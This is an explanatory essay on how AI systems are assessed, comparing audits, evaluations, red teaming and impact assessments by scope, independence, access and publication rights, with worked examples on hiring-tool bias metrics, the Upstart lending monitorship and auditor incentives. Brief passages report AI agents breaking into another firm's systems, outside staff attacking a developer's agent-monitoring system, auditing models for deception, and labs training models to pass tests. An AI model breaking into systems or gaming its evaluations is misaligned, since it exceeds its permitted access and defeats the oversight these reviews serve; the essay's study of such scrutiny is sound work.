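# Matching AI Scrutiny to Its Purpose: From Internal Review to Adversarial External Testing

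## Kinds of scrutiny and how they differ

An AI assessment is an organized examination of an AI system or the organization behind it. The reviewer may want to find faults, estimate harm, check a claim or determine whether a company has obeyed the law. Organizations that build AI systems (developers) assess their own products, and some organizations that use those products (deployers) assess them too. Consulting firms do assessments for a fee, regulators do them under legal powers, and journalists and academics often do them without asking permission. People call this work auditing, evaluation, red teaming, impact assessment or assurance, but they use these names so loosely that a reader can learn little from the name alone about what a reviewer did.

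Engineers who build a tool that scores job applicants for recruiters can read its code, inspect the past hiring decisions it learned from, and run it again with one input removed. If they find that it marks women down, they can fix it or drop it before it is used on any applicant. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock et al., 2022), a survey of the auditing field, describes how Amazon abandoned a possible hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against female applicants. The case made headlines in 2018, but companies seldom disclose such reviews or say whether anyone acted on them.

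The contract determines what a hired auditor sees. The researchers Wilson and Mislove worked as contractors for pymetrics, a company that sells candidate screening. They examined its code and tested its performance on deliberately biased data. An auditor in that position can tell employers whether a vendor's claim about bias is accurate and urge the vendor to make changes, but the vendor decides whether to make them.

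A journalist doesn't have the tool's code or a contract with its vendor, but she can send in test applications, interview people the tool rejected, and compare outcomes wherever she can get records. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, did similar work on a score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It showed that the score falsely flagged Black defendants as likely reoffenders at higher rates than white defendants. A journalist arrives after the tool has already turned people away and can't fix it, but she can tell the applicants and the legislature what the vendor would have kept to itself.

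### Where the practice comes from

These tests began with audit studies of housing discrimination, in which researchers ran controlled field experiments to see whether landlords refused members of a protected group or offered them worse terms. Usually, two testers who differed only in race asked about the same home. In *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil-liberties nonprofit, Bogen (2025) traces many of today's narrow tests of AI systems to these studies.

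In the 2010s, researchers and reporters applied the idea to software. Academic work grew quickly. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) found 341 audit studies from 2018 to 2022 in a search of computing conferences alone. Attention has since spread to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, whose developers let selected outsiders test them before release. Most of those outsiders have worked through an external interface, sending inputs and reading outputs. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) date the first exception to March 2026, when the research organization METR sent one staff member to work inside the AI developer Anthropic. For three weeks, that person attacked part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents.

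AI auditing also borrowed from other fields. Birhane and colleagues note that some auditors of language models modeled their work on security audits, while internal audit teams drew on finance, aerospace and medical devices. Each field brought its own vocabulary, which probably explains much of the confusion over terms.

### What the words mean

*Assessment* is the broadest term. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses it for any activity that involves evaluation, verification or both. *Evaluation* measures or characterizes the properties of a system or an organization. *Verification* checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training.

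An *audit* is an assessment against stated criteria that ends in a reported conclusion. The international standard, ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2018), similarly defines it as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for judging how far an organization meets the criteria. Birhane and colleagues also require an audit to name a real target, measure it against articulated expectations, and aim at accountability. Their definition can include a newspaper investigation but excludes a paper on fairness in the abstract. Yet Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, observe that oversight by journalists, nonprofits and academics is "not conventionally considered" auditing. Inioluwa Deborah Raji is an author of both papers, so the difference reflects how the term is conventionally used more than a disagreement between researchers.

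AI researchers often use *evaluation* to mean only a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions with automatic scoring. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against this narrow use because evaluation also includes studies with human participants, which support different conclusions.

*Red teaming* is testing that deliberately tries to make a system fail or produce harmful output. The tester adapts to what the system does, whereas a benchmark gives every system the same inputs. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that the line between automated red teaming and safety benchmarking is now blurred. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) adds to its working definition that the developer typically collaborates.

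Bogen objects to the term "red teaming" on more practical grounds, because people use it for exercises with different purposes. Some want to discover harms that nobody foresaw, which takes a varied group of testers who are free to explore. Others want to find out whether a known safeguard holds, which takes specialists and perhaps a strict protocol. A law that requires only "red teaming" lets the company choose which kind to do.

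An *impact assessment* is a study of how a system will affect people. The organization being assessed usually carries it out. Raji and colleagues describe it as more open-ended and less strictly defined than an audit, with room to consider the trade-offs behind a decision to release. It can still take a rigid form. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes Canada's version for federal agencies as a questionnaire with 51 questions on risk and 34 on mitigation.

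Brundage and colleagues, like accountants, use *assurance* to mean justified confidence that a claim about a system or organization is true, which a good audit gives its readers. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) instead use the word for an activity that examines both the process of building a system and the result, continues throughout the system's life, and aims at improvement. They contrast it with audits, which they regard as retrospective and punitive, though they acknowledge that earlier writers called much the same activity an audit. A company that buys "AI assurance" may therefore get either a conclusion to show its customers or months of help with its development process.

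### First, second and third party

AI policy writers commonly sort reviewers by their relationship to the organization they review. In a *first-party* assessment, the organization examines itself. In a *second-party* assessment, someone under contract to the organization examines it, and in a *third-party* assessment, someone without such a tie does. Costanza-Chock and colleagues use the terms this way, as does *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a study of European audit rules.

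Quality managers have long used the terms first-, second- and third-party differently. Under the ISO standard, a first-party audit is one that an organization conducts or has others conduct on its behalf. The American National Standards Institute's guide *1st, 2nd & 3rd Party Audits Explained* notes that an outside consultant who works for the organization's own purposes is therefore still first-party. The second party is typically a customer who inspects a supplier. Third parties are certifiers and government agencies, and a certifier may well be paid by the company it certifies.

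Sources disagree about which auditors are "internal" and which are "external." Birhane and colleagues call any auditor with a contractual relationship to the audit target internal. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, reserve "internal" for an organization's own audit team and count audit firms, researchers and civil society groups as external. Cen and Alur also call hired firms external, but use a separate term for reviewers whom nobody hired.

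| Source | The company's own audit staff | A firm the company hires | A journalist with no contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birhane and colleagues | internal | internal | external |
| Verma and colleagues | internal | external | external |
| Cen and Alur | internal | external | third-party |
| Costanza-Chock and colleagues | first-party | second-party | third-party |
| ISO | first-party | first-party, or third-party if it certifies | not covered |

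Researchers also disagree about whether auditors required by law count as internal or external. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo yearly audits by "independent auditors". Birhane and colleagues give these auditors as their example of internal auditors, while Cen and Alur list them as external.

Even under the policy writers' definitions, the line between second and third party is blurry, because a contract can leave a reviewer with almost full independence or almost none. Facebook engaged the nonprofit Business for Social Responsibility in 2018 to study the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. Raji and colleagues cite this as a third-party audit, although it is second-party by the contract test. When pymetrics promoted its contractors' work as a "third-party audit", many members of the research community where the study appeared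 objected in an open letter that the company had funded it and that several employees were among its authors. Kim and colleagues set the loosest standard, requiring only that reviewers come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, this would allow a colleague from another department.

### Two dimensions: scope and independence

In their report, Bogen and her team place assessment efforts from industry, academia and government along two dimensions instead of relying on labels. *Scope of inquiry* is the breadth of the question, from open exploration through structured and focused inquiries to one defined metric. *Independence* is how little control the examined organization has over the questions, the reviewer's income and the publication of findings, and Bogen grades it as low, moderate or high.

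Six familiar activities show the range.

| Activity | Scope of inquiry | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's staff probe a new model before release for any harm they can find | Exploratory | Low |
| A developer scores its own model on a toxicity benchmark | Specific | Low |
| A company engages a nonprofit to check its product against a list of human rights | Structured | Moderate |
| An auditor measures a hiring tool's selection rates under New York City's Local Law 144 | Specific | Moderate to high |
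| Academics compare the error rates of commercial face-analysis products by gender and skin tone | Specific | High |
| Activists collect accounts of harm from people subject to an AI system | Exploratory | High |

In her May talk, *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem*, Bogen (2025) herself places the New York audits and the pre-release probing. The other placements follow from her definitions, and changing the contract could move the nonprofit's study up or down.

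A review's breadth is separate from its independence, though people often assume that an outside review is also a broad one. Breadth is how much the question covers, and independence describes the relationship between the people who ask it and the people affected by the answer. The toxicity benchmark and the face-analysis study are both narrow measurements that differ only in their independence.

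Weakness on each dimension also causes a different problem. New York's law requires an "impact ratio," which is the rate at which the tool selects one demographic group divided by the rate for the group it selects most. Bogen considers this excellent for comparing tools but poorly suited to finding new forms of discrimination. A more independent auditor would not help with that, since they would still compute the same ratio. Pre-release probing by staff, by contrast, may well find a harm that nobody expected, but outsiders have little reason to be reassured when a company reports that its staff found nothing serious.

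Bogen rightly says that the dimensions move only "somewhat independently". For example, reviewers who have no relationship with a company usually have to wait until its product is on the market and then work from the outside, which limits the questions they can answer.

### Access and the right to publish

Two further settings account for much of what the grid leaves out, and the first is *access*. With *black-box* access, a reviewer can only send inputs and see outputs. With *white-box* access, the reviewer can inspect the model's internal workings, such as its weights (the numbers that training produces). *Outside-the-box* access extends to resources around the model, such as training data, documents, logs and staff.

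More independent reviewers tend to get less access, because companies give access to people with whom they have agreements, but this is not inevitable. Charnock and colleagues propose that outside evaluators work inside AI companies with access like an employee's while keeping editorial control of their reports. In practice, working on site still does not guarantee full access. In July and August 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another research organization, spent six days inside OpenAI to investigate how the company's AI agents had broken into the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or directly access relevant data about the infrastructure.

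The other setting is the *right to publish*. Bogen treats control over disclosure as part of independence, but I discuss it separately because otherwise similar contracts can differ on it. She gives two examples from hiring. HireVue, which sells assessments of video interviews, hired the firm ORCAA to audit its product, then required readers to accept a legal agreement before seeing the report. The pymetrics contract barred the company from editing the findings or limiting their circulation, except to protect proprietary information. For frontier models, Charnock and colleagues describe a range of possible disclosures, from not revealing that a review took place, to stating only that it did, to publishing a summary or a detailed report. Brundage and colleagues find that developers can currently exert substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws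 on non-public information.

### Theories of change

A *theory of change* is the chain of steps by which an assessment should lead to a better outcome. The chain was short for Amazon's hiring algorithm, where reviewers found the bias and the company abandoned the project. A journalist's chain is longer because readers must care, and then a regulator, a court or a worried customer must push the vendor to act.

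Assessments do sometimes lead to the change they were meant to produce. The face-analysis study Gender Shades reported error rates for each combination of gender and skin tone, and its researchers credit that narrow focus with moving three major providers to reduce the disparities substantially. But Birhane and colleagues found that only a subset of AI audits lead to the accountability the auditors want. Bogen observes that people who call for assessments often leave their theory of change unstated, which makes it hard to debate whether a given assessment is useful. If an auditor calculates a hiring tool's impact ratio correctly but sends it to an office with no power over the tool, the applicants will be no better off.

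## Stating the aim and framing the question

Whoever commissions an assessment should settle four things before choosing a method or a reviewer, so that the finding reaches someone who can use it. Suppose an employer is considering buying a tool that screens job applications but worries that it treats women unfairly.

1. Name the decision that the assessment should influence. "Is the tool fair?" is a topic, while "Do we switch it on in March?" is a decision.
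2. Name the person who takes it. At the employer this might be the head of recruitment. If the aim is to change the tool itself, it is someone at the vendor.
3. Say what finding would change that person's mind. If the head of recruitment would go ahead whatever the reviewers found, the employer should pick another decision or save its money.
4. Say why she would act on the finding. She may fear a lawsuit, or the board may have told her that the tool can't go live until it passes.

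People often leave out why anyone should act on the findings. In her talk, Bogen described audits and evaluations that found a problem, which people called interesting before carrying on as planned. She advises stating the consequences of each possible conclusion before the work starts.

### Four goals

The employer also needs to know what kind of help it wants. Bogen collected the goals that researchers, advocates, policymakers and practitioners have for assessments and sorted them into four groups.

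*Inform* covers work that helps people understand a system and its risks. One sub-goal is to estimate how common and severe each harm is, so that a developer knows which to fix first. *Evaluate* covers judgments about whether something is good enough, such as testing a model against a preset limit before deployment. *Communicate* covers making a system understandable to people outside the team, for instance by sharing findings with regulators and researchers who can build on them. *Change* means altering what somebody does. A typical sub-goal is to gather evidence that a rejected applicant could use in a legal challenge.

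One study can serve more than one of these goals, but the goals can conflict. Staff who want to learn what is wrong with their product need to write down their worst suspicions. Bogen notes that a company's lawyers may resist such records because an opponent could demand them later. An exercise meant to inform the engineers is therefore less useful if everyone expects it to become evidence in court.

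People who agree that they want "an audit" may have different goals for it. Some want companies to show that they meet a set of requirements, which takes written guidelines and a reasonably independent checker. Others want to prepare for enforcement, which takes proof that a system's outputs broke a rule. Bogen found that nearly all the goals rest on the assumption that the assessment will somehow push an institution to reduce the risk, and that people differ widely on how.

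### The chain from finding to fixing

For the hiring tool, the theory of change has three links. Reviewers must find the flaw, the finding must reach someone who can act on it, and that person must act. A rough calculation with entirely invented numbers helps compare two routes.

In the first route, the vendor's own staff review the tool. Because they can see the code and the data, they have a 0.7 chance of finding a given flaw. They have a 0.9 chance of getting the finding to the product manager, but the launch is so close that there is only a 0.3 chance she fixes it. The chance that the review removes the flaw is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.3 ≈ 0.19.

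In the other route, a newspaper investigates from outside. Reporters have only a 0.3 chance of finding the flaw. If they find it, their story has a 0.9 chance of reaching the vendor's executives, who are embarrassed and have a 0.8 chance of fixing it. The chance that this route gets the flaw fixed is therefore 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.22.

The newspaper's higher total, 0.22 against 0.19, is not a good reason to choose it, because the order would flip if the reporters' chance of finding the flaw were 0.25, which would lower their total to 0.18. The calculation is more useful for showing where each route is weak. Adding 0.1 to the manager's chance of acting raises the internal total from 0.19 to 0.25, while adding 0.1 to the staff's chance of finding the flaw raises it only to 0.22. The gain from improving one link is the improvement multiplied by the probabilities of the other two, so the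 same improvement always raises the total most when it is made to the weakest link.

The choice therefore depends on which weak step someone can fix. Suppose the vendor's board promises to delay the launch whenever reviewers find a serious flaw, and this raises the chance that the manager acts on a finding from 0.3 to 0.6. The internal review's overall chance of success then rises to 0.38. To match that, the reporters would need a better than even chance of finding the flaw. If the board won't make this promise, hiring more testers will do little good, and the money may be better spent on helping outsiders find the flaw.

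The multiplication is valid only if each number is the chance that a step succeeds *given that the earlier steps succeeded*. Suppose half of the tool's flaws are cheap to fix and half are expensive. Staff find 90% of the cheap ones, and the manager would fix 55% of those that reach her. They find 50% of the expensive ones, and she would fix 5% of those that reach her. The simple averages are still 0.7 and 0.3, but the true total is 0.23 because the manager is more willing to fix the flaws that staff find more often. The total also hides the fact that the review removes about 45% of the cheap flaws but only about 2% of the expensive ones.

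The sum also gives the same weight to a flaw fixed before launch as to one fixed after the tool has turned away ten thousand people. It leaves out deterrence, which Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) includes. An AI lab that expects an audit, and consequences for failing it, may become more careful before the audit begins.

### What outside auditors add to the chain

Apollo Research audits frontier models, focusing initially on deception by the models. It obviously stands to gain from outside auditing, but it is unusually explicit about how it expects auditing to work. It divides audits by what they examine, and each kind informs a different decision. An audit of a training plan can affect whether a lab trains a model. A deployment audit covers who may use the finished model and with what tools, and a security audit covers whether someone could steal it. Evaluations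 test the model for dangerous abilities or tendencies, and governance audits examine the institutions that make these decisions.

Apollo then lists nine ways external auditors can improve on a lab's internal team. Sorting them by the link each one strengthens makes them easier to compare.

Four of the advantages of outside auditors mainly help with finding problems. Outsiders have less reason than colleagues to be lenient, they see several labs' systems and can reuse their tools, and they may put profits into research on better audits. They also add a layer of checking. If two audits each catch 70% of flaws and miss flaws independently, together they catch 91%. If both run the same test, the second may add nothing, so Apollo wants the methods to be as uncorrelated as possible.

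External auditors can also help spread findings. They can be more open about their methods than a lab that fears its competitors, and they can publish summaries of progress and risks across the industry. They can also compare labs' safety cultures and report any careless lab to its leadership and to regulators.

The remaining two, technical help for regulators and lobbying for better rules, bear most directly on whether a lab acts. Both depend on a government, which makes action the weakest part of Apollo's case, as Apollo acknowledges. In 2023 auditors could only make recommendations that labs were free to ignore, and Apollo wrote that if recommendations don't lead to safety improvements, "there is not much point in doing audits." Its theory assumes that regulation will eventually require specific actions after specific results. Until then, someone who hires an outside auditor mostly gets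 better finding and wider reporting, and has to arrange the third link, action, separately, for example in a contract.

### How broad a question to ask

Once the aim is clear, the next choice is the scope of inquiry. Bogen describes four levels of breadth, and the employer would ask quite different questions about the same hiring tool at each one.

| Breadth | Question about the hiring tool | What it can find | What it will probably miss |
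|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | How might this tool hurt people? | Harms that nobody had listed, such as recruiters who stop reading low-scored applications | How often each harm happens |
| Structured | Does it threaten any of the rights on this list? | Listed harms that the developer neglected | Harms missing from the list |
| Focused | Does it disadvantage women, and if so, how? | The causes of one harm, including how recruiters use the scores | Harms of other kinds |
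| Specific | Is women's selection rate at least 80% of men's? | A result that buyers can compare across tools | Any harm that doesn't move the number |

Exploratory work suits new or general-purpose technology, and cases where a field settled too early on the wrong measurements. In one of Bogen's examples, a hospital introduced an AI system for patient care, and the developers and a group of social scientists studied the introduction without a fixed list of questions. They learned how much depended on the nurses who interpreted the system's recommendations and passed them on, which a test of the model's accuracy could not have shown. But exploration takes time and skill, and critics can dismiss it as unrigorous. An organization that explores its own product can also avoid the topics that would embarrass it most.

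In structured testing, the list of problems to look for largely determines what testers find. At the hacker conference DEF CON, a public red-teaming event gave participants 21 categories, including bad arithmetic, political misinformation and claims that the AI is sentient. The list that Bogen reproduces from MLCommons, an industry group that builds benchmarks, includes violent crime, indiscriminate weapons and suicide. Neither list includes these examples from the other, and a developer could work diligently through either one and still miss a serious problem. Even so, a shared list keeps teams from arguing for weeks about where to begin and makes it harder for a company to pretend it had never heard of a well-known harm.

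Focused work examines one harm by several methods. Bogen points to research on the scores that US courts use to decide whether to release defendants before trial. Researchers and advocates started with statistical comparisons and went on to show the many ways these scoring systems contribute to injustice. The weakness of focused work is that no fixed method defines a complete study, so a company can leave out the most damaging part of a question and still claim to have studied it.

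### One name, two exercises

Red teaming illustrates why evaluators should choose a question before a method, because looking for unforeseen harms and testing a known safeguard require different testers and protocols. Bogen reports that OpenAI asked GPT-4o's red teamers to do both, exploring the model for novel risks and stress-testing the protections against known ones. This can work if the organizers plan and report the two parts separately.

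The difference matters most when testers find nothing. Suppose specialists try 300 times to get a chatbot to explain how to make a particular poison, using prompts drawn at random from a defined set of attacks, and every attempt fails. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of attacks from that set would succeed. They learn little about cleverer attacks outside the set, but the result is usable. Now suppose 300 volunteers chat with the same model as they please and report no harm. Nobody can make the same calculation, because nobody defined an attempt or a success. But if one volunteer finds a new kind of harm, the exploration has achieved its purpose, even though nobody yet knows how common the harm is.

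### A narrow question worked through

A specific question seems easiest to answer. Suppose the hiring tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men. The impact ratio, which New York City's hiring-audit law uses, is 0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

US regulators have long used 0.8 as a rule of thumb. Under the employment guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The tool fails by that rule, but we can't tell from the ratio alone whether the gap could be due to chance, which depends on how many people applied.

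The usual check divides the gap between the two rates by the gap that chance alone would typically produce. The result is called *z*, and by convention a value beyond about 2 in either direction counts as statistically significant. With 100 women and 100 men, the overall selection rate is 35%, so

z = (0.40 − 0.30) ÷ √(0.35 × 0.65 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.10 ÷ 0.067 ≈ 1.5.

With 1,000 people in each group, the same gap gives a z of about 4.7. The last row below adds a tool with a smaller gap and many more applicants.

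| People in each group | Women selected | Men selected | Impact ratio | z | Chance of a gap at least this large if the true rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 40 | 0.75 | 1.5 | About 14% |
| 1,000 | 300 | 400 | 0.75 | 4.7 | About 3 in a million |
| 10,000 | 3,600 | 4,000 | 0.90 | 5.8 | Less than 1 in 100 million |

The tool fails the four-fifths rule in the first row, although the gap could easily be due to chance, and passes in the last row, although the gap is almost certainly real. Under the federal guidelines, a larger gap may not count as adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, and a smaller one may count if it is significant in both statistical and practical terms.

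Used without those exceptions, the rule makes many mistakes. Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact*, ran simulations in which the groups did not differ, and the rule still often signaled adverse impact. In the hiring example, if the tool really selects 35% of both women and men, and 100 of each apply, one group's selection rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's by chance roughly one time in four. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule* adds that the rule also misses many real cases.

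The 0.8 figure is also losing official standing. The US Justice Department concluded in June 2026 that the guidelines' approach to disparate impact conflicts with federal employment law, according to the law firm NT Lakis, and the federal personnel office has since removed references to the guidelines from its regulations. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission planned to rescind the interpretive parts of the guidelines, and the National Law Review reported that its agenda projected final action for November 2026. An employer that adopts 0.8 now should therefore have its own reason for choosing it.

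It should also decide how much data to collect. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference between 30% and 40%, it needs about 350 people in each group. If it can get only 100 per group, it should decide in advance what to do if the ratio is worrying but not statistically significant. It might run the tool for another month without acting on the scores, then test again.

### Why thresholds come first

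Bogen gives two reasons to define an acceptable result before the test. Without a threshold, a bad result is less likely to prompt action, and assessors can explain it away. A long dispute over a lending company shows how much can depend on a threshold that nobody set.

Upstart's platform uses machine learning to predict whether people will repay loans. Its model considers applicants' education, and two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, feared that this disadvantaged Black borrowers and other borrowers of color. In December 2020, under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), the three parties appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor, which Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million. The monitor would test whether the model harmed any protected group and, if it did, look for less discriminatory alternatives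 that "maintain the Model's predictiveness."

The agreement dealt with acting on the monitor's recommendations better than most. Upstart promised to adopt them within a commercially reasonable time. If it refused, the advocacy groups could end the agreement and would no longer be bound by their promise not to sue over discrimination. However, no one defined "maintain" numerically.

Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2024) reports that the monitor found the model approved Black applicants at lower rates, by a statistically and practically significant margin. Upstart accepted the monitor's rule that an impact ratio below 0.90 calls for a search for alternatives, which is stricter than the four-fifths rule. The monitor also identified an alternative model that would probably have reduced the gap, although Upstart updated its own model before the analysis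 was finished. The two sides disagreed about how much accuracy an alternative could lose and still be acceptable, not about the size of the gap.

The monitor and Upstart measured the loss differently. The monitor estimated the existing model's likely range of performance and accepted any alternative whose estimated performance fell within it. Upstart compared the two models directly and estimated the uncertainty in the difference between them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the existing model scores 80 points for accuracy, give or take 2, and a fairer model scores 79. The monitor accepts the fairer model because 79 lies between 78 and 82. Upstart tests both models on the same loans. A batch of unpredictable borrowers lowers both scores, so the difference may be much steadier than either score, say 1 point, give or take 0.3. The fairer model is measurably worse by that method, so Upstart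 rejects it.

Both calculations can be correct. Upstart's shows whether the alternative is less accurate, while the monitor wanted to know whether the loss was big enough to matter in practice. Upstart replied that its whole business depends on accurate predictions because the lenders and investors who supply the money are highly sensitive to them. The monitor was not persuaded, but its own estimates of the effect on the business were mixed, and it conceded that a court might side with Upstart.

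The monitor's strongest point is that a lender will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model if it permits no loss of accuracy. Developers tune the existing model to score as well as possible on the chosen measure, so an alternative will usually score at least slightly lower. The monitor warned that even an elaborate testing program could then become "window-dressing." Upstart maintained that its approach could still reduce disparities substantially, a claim the monitor did not verify.

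Some other lenders avoid this argument by setting a limit in advance. Relman Colfax gives the example of a lender that tolerates a 5% drop in performance between a model's development data and later data before it rebuilds the model. The lender can tolerate the same 5% drop when it considers switching to a fairer model. The limit may be too generous or too strict, but the lender chose it for ordinary business reasons, before knowing which alternative the limit would allow.

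At Upstart, the monitor recommended its standard in September 2022, nearly two years after the parties signed. By then each side could see how a given standard would affect it. The standard was still unresolved when the monitorship ended in March 2024, although Upstart had adopted nearly all of the other recommendations. If the parties had tried to agree on a number in 2020, they might have failed and never signed. But they would have discovered the disagreement before they had put money and work into testing, and before either side knew whom a given number would favor.

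For the hiring tool, this means the employer should write down more than the 0.8 threshold. It should state which groups it will compare, how many applicants it will test, and what it will do if the result is 0.75. It should also decide how much accuracy in predicting good hires it would give up for a fairer version. Upstart's case suggests that people forget this last number most easily.

### The trouble with narrow metrics

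Even a well-chosen threshold can only catch problems that its metric measures. Relman Colfax warns that a lender's marketing can screen out disadvantaged people before they apply. If the remaining applicants are equally creditworthy across groups, the lending model may approve every group at the same rate, and the resulting impact ratio of 1.0 would be accurate but badly misleading. Bogen adds that a system can pass statistical tests for bias while still relying on unacceptable stereotypes.

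People also change their behavior when they have to meet a number. If employers buy only tools with a ratio above 0.8, a vendor can pass a few more women to the first interview and let a later stage reject them, which raises the ratio without getting any more women hired. Apollo Research expects similar behavior from AI labs, which may train their models, directly or indirectly, to pass whatever tests auditors use. It therefore suggests keeping some tests secret.

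Defenders of narrow metrics reply that vague inquiries seldom force anyone to act. Bogen, who is wary of narrow metrics herself, largely agrees. She accepts that a disorderly mix of analyses may do less for accountability than one clear measure with known flaws, and that arguments over method let a company avoid discussing the harm. Under the European Union's Digital Services Act, auditors of large platforms must reach a verdict of "positive," "positive with comments" or "negative." But Bogen doubts that these audits will prompt the right changes until someone sets concrete expectations for how platforms should handle specific risks.

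The reply is persuasive about action, but it does nothing for harms that nobody has thought to measure. Upstart's case also shows that a narrow, quantitative question can end in stalemate if the parties haven't agreed on what counts as an acceptable answer. Which side deserves more weight therefore depends on whether the main obstacle is identifying the harm or acting on it. A broad inquiry is worth the effort when people don't yet know what is going wrong. But if everyone knows about the harm and the responsible manager keeps putting off a fix, more exploration gives her a reason to wait, and a numerical target with a deadline is more useful.

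Bogen recommends using broad inquiries to shape narrow ones, and following narrow ones with further exploration. The employer could start with a few weeks of interviews with recruiters and rejected applicants to decide which measurement matters, then set the threshold and run the test. The testers' report should also have space for problems that the metric doesn't cover. For example, a recruiter may mention in passing that nobody has opened a low-scored application since the trial began.

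## Deciding how independent the reviewer must be

The employer with the screening tool has a question and a threshold, and now has to decide who should run the test. The vendor's own staff would be quick and cheap. A university team would cost more and have less access to the tool, but rejected applicants might believe its findings. Since a more independent review is usually slower and more expensive, with less access, the employer should choose only as much independence as its aim requires. It can't judge how independent a review will be from the word "independent" in a proposal.

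### Five questions about control

A buyer can check most of what matters by asking who controls five things.

1. Who picks the reviewer? A company that can shop around has a reason to prefer an auditor known for mild reports.
2. Who sets the questions? A company can get an honest answer to a harmless question.
3. Who pays, and when? A client who owes a final installment on delivery has more leverage than one who paid in full at the start.
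4. Who can edit or block the report?
5. Who controls the reviewer's future work or access?

The last of these is the easiest to forget. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) ask whether evaluators can keep working from one model release to the next and attack a system without risking their access to it. They studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and the joint tests run by an international network of government AI safety institutes. Teams that designed the tests but did not control the computing power, money or model access never had more than partial independence. The researchers count a grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because a technology provider can't withdraw it at will, but they count free computing credits from a provider only in part. An evaluator may therefore be free to publish this year's report but lack the resources to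 produce next year's.

METR's early work shows that using an outside tester does not guarantee meaningful oversight. The group had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some people mistook it for an auditor. METR corrected them in 2024 in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, which describes the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide meaningful oversight. Non-disclosure agreements covered everything, so METR had no right to report its findings outside the labs. Nobody formally expected the findings to affect a release. The testers could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further on particular tasks) and never had access to the version that OpenAI released.

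METR's terms have since improved, though unevenly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a METR team has access like an employee's and METR publishes its own risk assessments. It also says that evaluators should hold no equity in the firm they evaluate. But Anthropic still chose METR, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic kept the power to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

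### Low, moderate and high independence

Each level of independence has its own theory of change, and each gives something up.

| Independence | Typical reviewer | How the review should lead to a better outcome | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Staff, or a consultant whose report the company controls | Reviewers see almost everything and speak frankly, and engineers fix the flaw before launch | Outsiders have little reason to trust a clean result, and managers can bury a bad one |
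| Moderate | A paid firm or university team whose contract protects its findings | The reviewer gets inside access and publishes a result that customers and regulators can use | The company still picks the reviewer and need not hire it again |
| High | A journalist or academic with no tie to the company | Publicity, lawsuits or regulators force the company to act | Usually access, early timing and a steady income |

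When internal staff find a problem, the company can suppress the finding to protect its own interests. Raji and colleagues recall that Google dismissed researchers on its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing critiques of large language models, which later proved central to the company's product plans. Facebook reportedly suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation.

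Even a highly independent reviewer can fail to measure something important. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency independent of face recognition vendors, regularly tested their products but for years did not measure differences between demographic groups. Raji and colleagues credit the Gender Shades study with changing that. Asian and African American people turned out to be up to 100 times more likely than white men to be misidentified.

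### What happened when Gujarat changed who paid

The best evidence that it matters who chooses and pays the reviewer comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain industrial plants there had to have outside auditors measure their pollution, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

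The researchers randomly divided the plants into two groups. One group carried on as before. In the other, they randomly assigned auditors to plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. They also sent engineers to some plants to repeat the measurements (a "back-check"), and in the second year they paid auditors partly for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were usually higher. Auditors working under the new rules reported more truthfully and falsely certified far fewer plants as compliant. The plants then cut their emissions. This last result matters most for audit design because it shows that more honest auditing led to less pollution.

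The researchers made the changes together, so the experiment does not show which one caused the effect. Adopting central payment alone may not produce the full effect.

AI evaluators face the same temptation to please a client, and back-checks would work well for them too. Suppose an evaluator runs 200 tests on the hiring tool and secretly improves 20 of the results. If a second team reruns 20 tests chosen at random, it has about an 89% chance of including at least one altered result. An evaluator who knows this has a good reason not to alter any.

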